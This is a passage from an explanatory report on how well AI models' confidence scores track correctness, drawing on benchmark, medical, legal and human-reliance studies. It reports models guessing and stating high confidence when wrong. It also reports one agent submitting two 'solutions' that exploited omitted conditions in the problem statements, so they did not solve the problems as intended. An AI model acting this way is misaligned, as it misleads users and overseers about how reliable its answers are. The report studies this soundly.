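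Some reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. A language model used to screen the written reasoning found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3, but in only one of 751 replies from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had an ECE of 0.040, less than half that of the best chat model, so memorization doesn't explain the reasoning models' whole advantage.

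Reasoning models had a much smaller advantage on the other question sets. On the science questions, their average ECE was about 0.06, compared with 0.07 for chat models. o3 had the worst ECE on that set, 0.15; it was right 98% of the time but stated 83% confidence. On the logic questions, the "reasoning" and "chat" labels are doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, counted as a chat model, got 97% right, while the two Claude Sonnet models, counted as reasoning models, got 42% and 45% right and were badly overconfident.

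Reasoning models also rounded less. Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their LifeEval replies, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

For three of the models, the researchers could compare stated confidence with token probabilities. The stated numbers were usually slightly better calibrated, and the token probabilities were higher. A model that has already written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning is almost certain to write C next, whether or not C is right.

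### Newer and more capable models

Tests of models from 2026 also show large differences. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked fifteen models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each, and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103, while five of the fifteen models did worse than random guessing. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is limited evidence of how well people do.

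The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a low score could mean only that a model answered most questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that its confidence helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that Gemini, the most accurate model, was not the best calibrated, but the top two scores were equal, so this is close to a tie.

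Within each generation of a company's models, the larger model had the better (lower) Brier score. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which was worse than the previous generation and the worst of all the models. The best models were underconfident on questions that only someone who had been there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that.

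More capable models usually have better calibration scores on a fixed set of questions, but part of the improvement comes from the questions becoming easier for them. On the logic questions in the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4o was 86% confident and right 36% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was 98% confident and right 97% of the time. Gemini looks well calibrated here mainly because its accuracy was high enough to match its confidence. Overconfidence can return when people give a better model harder work.

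Confidence scores can also fail to track correctness when the task is unusual. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify the answer written by a seventeen-year-old. For five of them, higher-confidence answers were either no more likely to be right or less likely. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a score was a better indicator of which model had given it than of whether the answer was right.

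Users cannot count on developers to publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine recent model reports and found none in any of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists one test under "Hallucinations", which measures performance in cases that users had flagged. A doctor could not use an error rate on flagged conversations to work out how often the model is right when it states 90% confidence.

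### Guessing when the model does not know

Recent model launches more often come with a different number, the rate at which a model guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law and health. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, has since replaced some of the questions. A model may decline to answer, and its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a "hallucination rate":

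guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. For four models, the published figures are enough to work out roughly what happens to every 100 questions:

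| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of any model. It guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly, but there are few of those. For someone who sees only the answers a model chooses to give, the share of those answers that are correct is more useful than the net score. That share is about 87% for Fable, 79% for Opus, 93% for Carbon and 96% for Argon.

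The guessing rate measures how readily a model abstains, not how well it is calibrated, because it doesn't depend on stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, answers them all with a stated confidence of 60%, and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, and answering was the right choice, since a guess raises the expected net score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Yet its guessing rate is 100%. Conversely, if Carbon stated 100% confidence in every answer it gave, it would be overconfident by about 7 points despite its low guessing rate.

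The rate also does not fall steadily as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the revised questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 50%, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, rose to 59%. Gemini 4 Carbon answers more questions correctly than Argon but also guesses more. Its rate rises from 4% with medium reasoning effort to 11% with high. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, 8%, so a model does not need broad knowledge to decline often. These differences suggest that the rate depends heavily on how developers train and configure a model, and the usual tests reward guessing.

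### Predicting success on long tasks

An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, needs to judge whether it can finish the task and whether it has done so. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested the first ability on research mathematics. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model since succeeded by GPT-6, to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

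After removing problems that someone had already solved and problems with faulty wording, the researchers had 87 left. The model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for reporting 50% confidence on every problem.

The scores still helped to rank the problems. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems it scored below 60%, and 3 of the 8 it scored between 80% and 89%. AUROC was 0.71, though with only nine successes the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it scored at 75% or above and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done better to start with the high scores.

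Part of the overconfidence comes from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates contain random error, the problems it rates above 50% will include many it overrated and leave out those it underrated. The result therefore does not show how far off the model would be on problems someone else picked. But selection is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly finished proof. In the problem it rated highest, at 90%, it reached a set of inequalities it could not prove.

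The study also has a little evidence on whether an agent can detect when it has finished. The model produced answers to 11 problems, but 2 of them exploited the fact that the written question left out conditions, and did not solve the problem the original mathematicians had meant. A formal proof checker would accept both, because it checks only the statement it receives.

If a model attempts a task only once, a tester cannot tell whether a failure reflects an overestimated chance of success or bad luck. *Blind Spots* (2026) addresses this by having models repeatedly attempt tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. Before starting a task, each model reads only the instructions and estimates its chance of success five times. *Blind Spots* then compares the average estimate with the share of attempts at that task that succeed.

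Repetition helps less with rare mistakes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that leading models sometimes take actions to which they assign a very low probability, and that standard calibration metrics will miss this. Suppose an agent that manages patient records wrongly deletes a record in one of every 10,000 decisions, but its scores give such deletions a probability of zero. The error adds only 0.0001 to its ECE. A test of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of containing no wrongful deletions, and a tester would need about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A hospital system that makes a million such decisions would lose about 100 records.

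## How well scores track correctness in medicine and law

Most tests of confidence in medicine use exam questions, because these have agreed answers. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave 2,000 of them to each of six models from 2024 and 2025. The questions came from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical exams, with 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model chose an answer and explained it, then rated its certainty from 0 to 100 in response to a second prompt.

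| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Gemini 2.5 ranked second on accuracy but fifth on calibration because it was overconfident. The small differences in error among the best-calibrated models mean little, though, because Boie and colleagues calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from 100 questions per specialty before averaging, and small samples inflate ECE. On 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that was right 89% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.025 if all its scores fell in one bin, and about 0.04 if they were spread evenly over three.

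Calibration error varied more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, it was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so this may be the usual overconfidence on hard questions. They also incorrectly write that an error of 0.10 means at least one decision in ten is confidently wrong. A model that always states 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time has the same error but is never highly confident.

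### Stated confidence or token probability

The way researchers obtain a score can matter as much as which model they test. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the United States medical licensing exam in 2024. Each model replied with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded the token probability of the letter. For GPT-4o, the best of the nine, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability. For Phi-3-Mini, the smallest and weakest, the figures were 0.51 and 0.71. Phi-3-Mini's token probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as GPT-4o's stated confidence did.

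Using token probability to decide which answers to review could save a hospital a lot of checking. GPT-4o answered 89 of every 100 questions correctly. With the best threshold for token probability, staff would review about 28 of every 100 answers and find nearly 10 of the 11 wrong ones. With the best threshold for stated confidence, they would review 38 and find 8. Bentegeac and colleagues chose both thresholds using the same questions they tested them on, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results. The best threshold for token probability also rounded to 100%, so a doctor could use the number to sort answers but not as the probability that an answer is correct.

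On general questions, Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, probably because their models reasoned in writing before choosing a letter. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for the letter straight away, so the letter's probability could still reflect the model's doubt. A hospital whose model reasons first may therefore not get the same benefit from token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues could not test Claude or Gemini, which did not provide token probabilities at the time.

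### Scans and radiology reports

Models do worse on medical images. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean medical society's website. The site's users, mostly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59% on these cases. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers compared the model's first stated confidence, the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and a combined score that multiplies an answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. If 12 of 20 runs choose an answer with an average confidence of 80%, its combined score is 48%. Each of the last three columns of the table gives the ECE first and the AUROC second.

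| Model | Accuracy (majority vote) | Stated once | Agreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.21 / 0.53 | 0.17 / 0.79 | 0.12 / 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.18 / 0.72 | 0.21 / 0.74 | 0.10 / 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.30 / 0.67 | 0.19 / 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.63 |

The combined score had the lowest ECE of the three for every model, but some of that gain is automatic. Multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a smaller number than either, so the method lowers every score, which helps any overconfident model. The gains in ranking were smaller, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 a single stated confidence had a higher AUROC. Han and colleagues also devised the combined score on these 94 cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones. The method is also slow, taking GPT-5 an average of 29 minutes per case for 20 runs, compared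 with 71 seconds for one. The researchers found that about ten runs were enough for stable results.

Another approach is to train a model to return probabilities instead of text. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, did this with a medical image model, borrowing the idea from Jev, and trained a second copy of the same model to write its answers. They then compared the two on held-out images:

| Task | ECE, written answers | ECE, direct probabilities |
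|---|---|---|
| Naming the organ or tissue | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Measurements of the heart and retina | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Accuracy was similar on every task except counting, where the text model's written answers were closer to the truth on average. The comparison somewhat favors the new model, which received more detailed training signals. The text model also does not produce a probability for each option, so Tang and Chen had to reconstruct one from its token probabilities. For cell counts, the reconstruction never ranked the true number first, even though the text model's written counts were the better ones. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the results do not show how either model would do at another hospital. Tang and Chen say that their results are not evidence of readiness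 for clinical use.

In a third study, *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports from a Boston hospital. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2024 and 2025, answered each question with and without the patient's age, sex, race and insurance, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Another language model graded the 12,000 answers, and its grades matched those of a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200. Accuracy was 98.1% for answers explaining medical terms but only 82.3% for answers about how certain a diagnosis was.

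Almost all the answers had a confidence of at least 8, including 129 (88.4%) of the 146 with clinically significant errors. GPT-4o mini's answers were inadequate 16.1% of the time, both overall and when its confidence was at least 8, so a high score didn't help patients identify adequate answers. Claude's low scores were more useful. Based on the published rates, only 3% or 4% of its answers scored below 8, but these included 10 of its 26 worst errors. A radiologist who checked only those answers would have caught these 10 errors, but the other 16 would still have reached patients.

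### When the right answer is not on the list

A doctor's list of possible diagnoses may omit the true one. To imitate this, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the right option in 500 MedMCQA exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 and asked each for a confidence score.

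GPT-4o chose the new option on 38% of the questions and GPT-5 on only 19%. But GPT-5 was less sure of its wrong choices. Its average confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69%, and 19% of its answers were wrong with a confidence of at least 80%, compared with 43% for GPT-4o. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was wrong with high confidence on 76% of the questions. A hospital that only counted abstentions would prefer GPT-4o, but if it sent every answer with a confidence below 80% to a doctor, it would let fewer errors through with GPT-5.

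A flaw in the test may make the models look worse than they are. Removing an option leaves the facts about the patient unchanged, so "insufficient information" often misdescribes the question. If a model works out the diagnosis but it isn't listed, the model has no accurate option to choose. "None of the above" would have been a fairer replacement.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, but left the questions themselves unchanged. Confidence and accuracy both barely changed. They interpret the stable confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but a calibrated model's confidence should stay the same if a warning doesn't affect its accuracy. To test whether confidence responds to missing information, researchers would need to delete a blood result or a symptom and compare the change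 in confidence with the change in accuracy.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, tested 23 models, including two versions of Jev, on 2,382 clinical questions using "none of the above". Most models had difficulty recognizing that the right answer was missing, even if they were otherwise accurate and consistent. In a wider test on 15 medical datasets, Jev was about as accurate as leading open models on text but much weaker on numbers. On one set of physiological measurements, it was right at most 28% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 53.5% of the time. Du and colleagues also got better probabilities from Jev by asking about each diagnosis in a separate yes-or-no question and rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. At every confidence threshold they tried, the answers that met it were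 right more often than with Jev's usual probabilities.

### A sepsis score in other hospitals

Older risk scores can perform worse when they are used at a new hospital. Epic, an American supplier of health-record software, offered hospitals a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 and poor calibration. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis, and it missed 67% of the patients who did.

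Performance also varied between hospitals. In 2023 Lyons and colleagues reported AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.73 at nine hospitals in one American network. Epic had revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later found that the original model had an AUROC of 0.87 when they counted scores from a patient's whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the model did little better than chance. Some of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they ordered. A hospital checking a risk score therefore needs to use only scores from early enough to change the patient's treatment.

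### Legal research

In law, the best-known failure is the invented court case. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues tested 2023 models on factual questions about randomly chosen American federal cases. The share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2, and the models tended to be overconfident. Commercial legal research tools reduce the problem by searching real documents before they answer, but in a 2025 study by much of the same team, such tools still gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries. That study did not test confidence scores.

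Few studies have tested confidence in law. The largest recent one, *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), uses the 5,314 questions in the test set of CaseHOLD, a dataset drawn from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick the summary of that case's holding, or what it decided. Demir added a "none of these" option to every question and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case. The test included four decision models, which, like Jev, return only probabilities, and six chatbot-style models, all in the versions available in October 2026. The table shows six of the ten.

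| Model | Chose a wrong holding when the right one was missing | Chose "none" when the right one was present |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30% | 26% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41% | 10% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices partly because it abstained often. Its probability for "none" was less informative than pplx-decider's (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.89), so a law firm could get better results from pplx-decider by setting its own threshold. Most of the chatbot-style models were low-cost versions run on a low reasoning setting, and the strongest models might do better.

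Demir tested stated confidence only in a pilot with GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 of the questions. When the right holding was missing, the model chose a wrong one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same questions. The scores were still useful for sorting answers, because rejecting answers with confidence below 90% removed many of the wrong choices. These calibration figures depend on how often the right holding is missing, which Demir set at 31%. If it were missing less often, GPT-6 Luna would make fewer confident mistakes and look better calibrated.

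A second model can also serve as a check. Gemini 3.8 Flash on its own chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of questions and sent 3.0% to a person unnecessarily. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, wrong holdings fell to 9.4% and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs k times as much as an unnecessary review, the total costs are

Gemini alone: 18.4k + 3.0

Gemini with the check: 9.4k + 12.7

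The check is worthwhile when k is above about 1.1. A wrong citation can lead to a fine or a referral to the bar, while an unnecessary review takes a lawyer a few minutes, so k is probably much higher.

For firms that cannot send client documents to an outside company, Demir trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions from public court opinions. The model can run on a single workstation. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.504 to 0.025, lower than Jev's 0.056, but it also reproduced many of Jev's mistakes because Jev's probabilities were its only training target.

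In a smaller study, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three chatbots that students and the public use: ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. In early 2026, they gave the chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law. Each chatbot gave a verdict and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot | Right | Average confidence | Wrong answers | Wrong with confidence 9 or 10 |
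|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave all its wrong answers a confidence of 9 or 10. ChatGPT's average confidence, read as 94%, was only 6 points above its accuracy, a gap that could be due to chance with only 60 problems. The prompt probably raised all the scores, since it told the chatbots to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict. All three chatbots did worst on ten problems about a 2018 change in the law. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the new rule, but they could not inspect the models to check.

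### What counts as correct in law

One of those ten problems shows why confidence in legal answers is hard to check. The 2018 change made it easier to force someone to carry out a contract, and the answer depended on whether it applies to contracts signed before 2018. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but withdrew that ruling in 2024, and the question remains open. Meta AI answered as if the question were settled and reported a confidence of 10. John and colleagues counted this as an error because, in their view, a reliable system should point out that the law is uncertain, although their prompt had asked for a definitive answer.

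Suppose a chatbot answers a legal question with "no, 60% confidence". Nobody could mark that right or wrong until a court ruled, and a higher court might later disagree. The 60% could also mean the chance that a court would rule this way, the share of lawyers who would agree, or the strength of the argument. An auditor can check the first of these against real judgments, but most disputes settle before judgment, and those that don't tend to be the ones where both sides thought they could win. A system that is well calibrated on decided cases could therefore be badly calibrated on the questions clients usually ask.

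CaseHOLD avoids most of these difficulties because its question is narrower. It treats the citing court's summary of an earlier case as the right answer, so a high score shows that a model can match that summary, not that the summary is fair. Lawyers also have to check that a case exists, supports the point, has not been overruled by a later court, and applies in their jurisdiction. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving false AI output. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real case for a point it does not support. Anyone reporting a single confidence score for a citation would need to state which of these checks it covers.

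### What exam questions leave out

Doctors can usually compare their judgment with an agreed diagnosis in the end, but exam questions make their work look simpler than it is. Exam writers have already picked out the relevant facts and made sure they point to one of the options. A doctor has to decide what to ask, which results to trust, and whether to act now or wait.

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 exam-style questions in which relying on familiar patterns leads to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes blood thinners, which usually suggests a risk of bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. In 53 of the questions, one option was to gather more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. Kim and colleagues asked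 each question 15 times and used the agreement between answers as the confidence score. By this measure, even the best models were overconfident. Testing calibration on ordinary exam questions would not have revealed this problem. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked 14 open models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 95.3% of the time, but 2.9% of its outputs contained clinically significant errors. In some cases it answered a question correctly but made a serious error when the same question was worded differently. Accuracy also varied by question. On whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, it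 ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% between models.

Calibration also varied considerably between the models, but the researchers had to convert their questions to multiple choice to measure it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of small models that answer questions about medical images, points out that calibration is harder with free-text answers, which can be partly right or too vague. If a child has a burst appendix and the system answers "appendicitis, 90% confidence", the diagnosis is right but omits the rupture, which makes the case urgent.

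Simulated consultations are closer to practice because the model has to work from a conversation with a patient. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests model confidence in such consultations, but acknowledges that they cannot fully capture real clinical work and calls for trials with health professionals.

Exams also contain a different mix of diseases from hospitals. Suppose half of the exam questions about children with abdominal pain describe appendicitis, and a model is right 90% of the time when it diagnoses appendicitis with 90% confidence. In those questions, the findings multiply the odds of appendicitis by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1. In an emergency department where one child in ten with such pain has appendicitis, the same findings raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, or a 50% probability. A model that does not allow for the lower rate would still report 90%.

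## What people do when they see a confidence score

In most high-stakes uses, an AI system gives advice and a person makes the decision. Showing a confidence score is useful only if it leads to better decisions. The person can err by following wrong advice or by rejecting right advice. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, call these errors misuse and disuse, and describe both as common among clinicians who get a second opinion from an AI.

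For a yes-or-no decision, suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the person agrees with a share f of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. Then

accuracy of the final decisions = a × f + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a person who always follows it is right 80% of the time. A person who rejects 5% of its right answers gets 4 of every 100 decisions wrong that the AI got right, and has to catch at least 4 of its 20 wrong answers to make up for them. A score that makes people trust every answer more leads them to reject fewer right answers but accept more wrong ones, and a score that makes them trust every answer less has the opposite effect. A score can reduce both errors only if it helps people tell which answers are wrong.

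### The gap between models and users

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much information chatbot users lose when they see an answer's prose without a confidence score. In the main experiments, 301 people read answers from three models that are now old and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with hidden confidence scores derived from the models' token probabilities. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) first and the AUROC second.

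| Model | Model's own score | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, wording matched to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.75 | 0.264 / 0.59 | 0.150 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.75 | 0.291 / 0.60 | 0.225 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 / 0.78 | 0.165 / 0.59 | 0.111 / 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence scores distinguished them much better, but the explanations did not convey that information. On the exam questions, users mostly erred by trusting the models too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers than people who did not.

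In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation was 115 words and the median short one was 34. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making them better at spotting errors, so a developer could make a chatbot seem more reliable just by letting it write more. AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

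The last column of the table shows the effect of matching the wording to the model's score. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "I am not sure" for scores up to 65%, "I am somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "I am sure" above that. Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match. They chose the cut-offs that worked best on those same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on new ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, users had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUROC of 0.65, which is still better than with ordinary explanations.

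The matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the exam questions. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. The wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they did not know enough to find better ones. Similarly, a patient who reads "I am not sure" about a drug dose can tell that the dose is doubtful but cannot correct it unless they can ask a pharmacist.

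Telling a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When the prompt asked for a short explanation of why it was not sure, it wrote that the velocities might differ and chose another option.

### Overall accuracy, confidence scores and past cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several ways of telling people how reliable an AI is. They asked 272 American adults to judge from census data whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 10 practice decisions and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether it was right. One group had no AI. The other four saw an AI's prediction, either alone or with one of three additions:

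- a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time
- its confidence in that prediction
- its past accuracy on similar people, along with its overall accuracy

The third addition resembles an earlier proposal in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) to tell users how an AI performs on particular subgroups.

The AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose the cases so that four of its eight errors had a low confidence score, which could warn people, and the other four had a misleadingly high one. The table's first column of figures gives the measured results. The other columns give approximate rates implied by the published regressions for a 37-year-old with an average practice result, so they do not match the first column exactly.

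| What people saw | Right decisions | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice, low score | Agreed with wrong advice, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 63% | 84% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 94% | 70% | 88% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% | 96% | 50% | 94% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 97% | 48% | 91% |

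Stating the overall accuracy made people more likely to agree with the AI in general, but it did not significantly improve their decisions compared with having no AI. Showing the confidence score did, and so did showing the record on similar people. Only these two groups beat the 80% that anyone could have achieved by always following the AI. The comparisons with the no-AI group are weaker evidence, however, because the researchers recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Among the randomly assigned groups, people who saw the confidence score did 3.5 percentage points better than people who saw only the prediction, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

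Most of the improvement came from people rejecting correct advice less often. They rejected about 7% of it without a confidence score and 4% with one. Agreement with wrong advice hardly changed overall, at about 74% without a score and 72% with one, because people rejected more of the errors with low scores but accepted more of those with high scores. People would presumably gain more from a system whose errors mostly had low scores, while a system with many errors with high scores could make their decisions worse.

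*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a medical journal article by several of the same researchers, uses this experiment to argue for showing doctors how an AI performed on similar past cases. The abstract correctly reports that this information helped and overall accuracy did not, but it omits that confidence scores helped just as much. It also calls the information especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. In the original data, people who had it were more likely to accept such errors than people who saw only the prediction. They accepted slightly fewer than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. Information about past cases could not have had much advantage over confidence scores in this experiment, because the researchers had selected cases where the two measures were both high or both low.

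In an older experiment on a similar task, seeing the AI's confidence score did not make people's final decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, then choose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of them saw a score, worded as "correct N times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". When the score was above 80%, they chose the AI's prediction more often than people who saw no score.

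Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because people and the AI found the same cases hard. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Suppose the AI has a calibrated confidence c in a yes-or-no answer, and the person is right in a share h of such cases. Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if

h > c

If the score is 60% and the person is right on 55% of such cases, they should still follow the AI, even though its answer is doubtful. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues, people without AI were almost as accurate as the AI, so they had more to contribute. The earlier experiment was also small, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

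A doctor who has examined the child with abdominal pain has information that the AI lacks, so h may well exceed c. But extra information does not guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues told some participants the person's marital status and pointed out that the AI did not have it. This did not significantly change how often those participants chose the AI's prediction.

### Doubt in words

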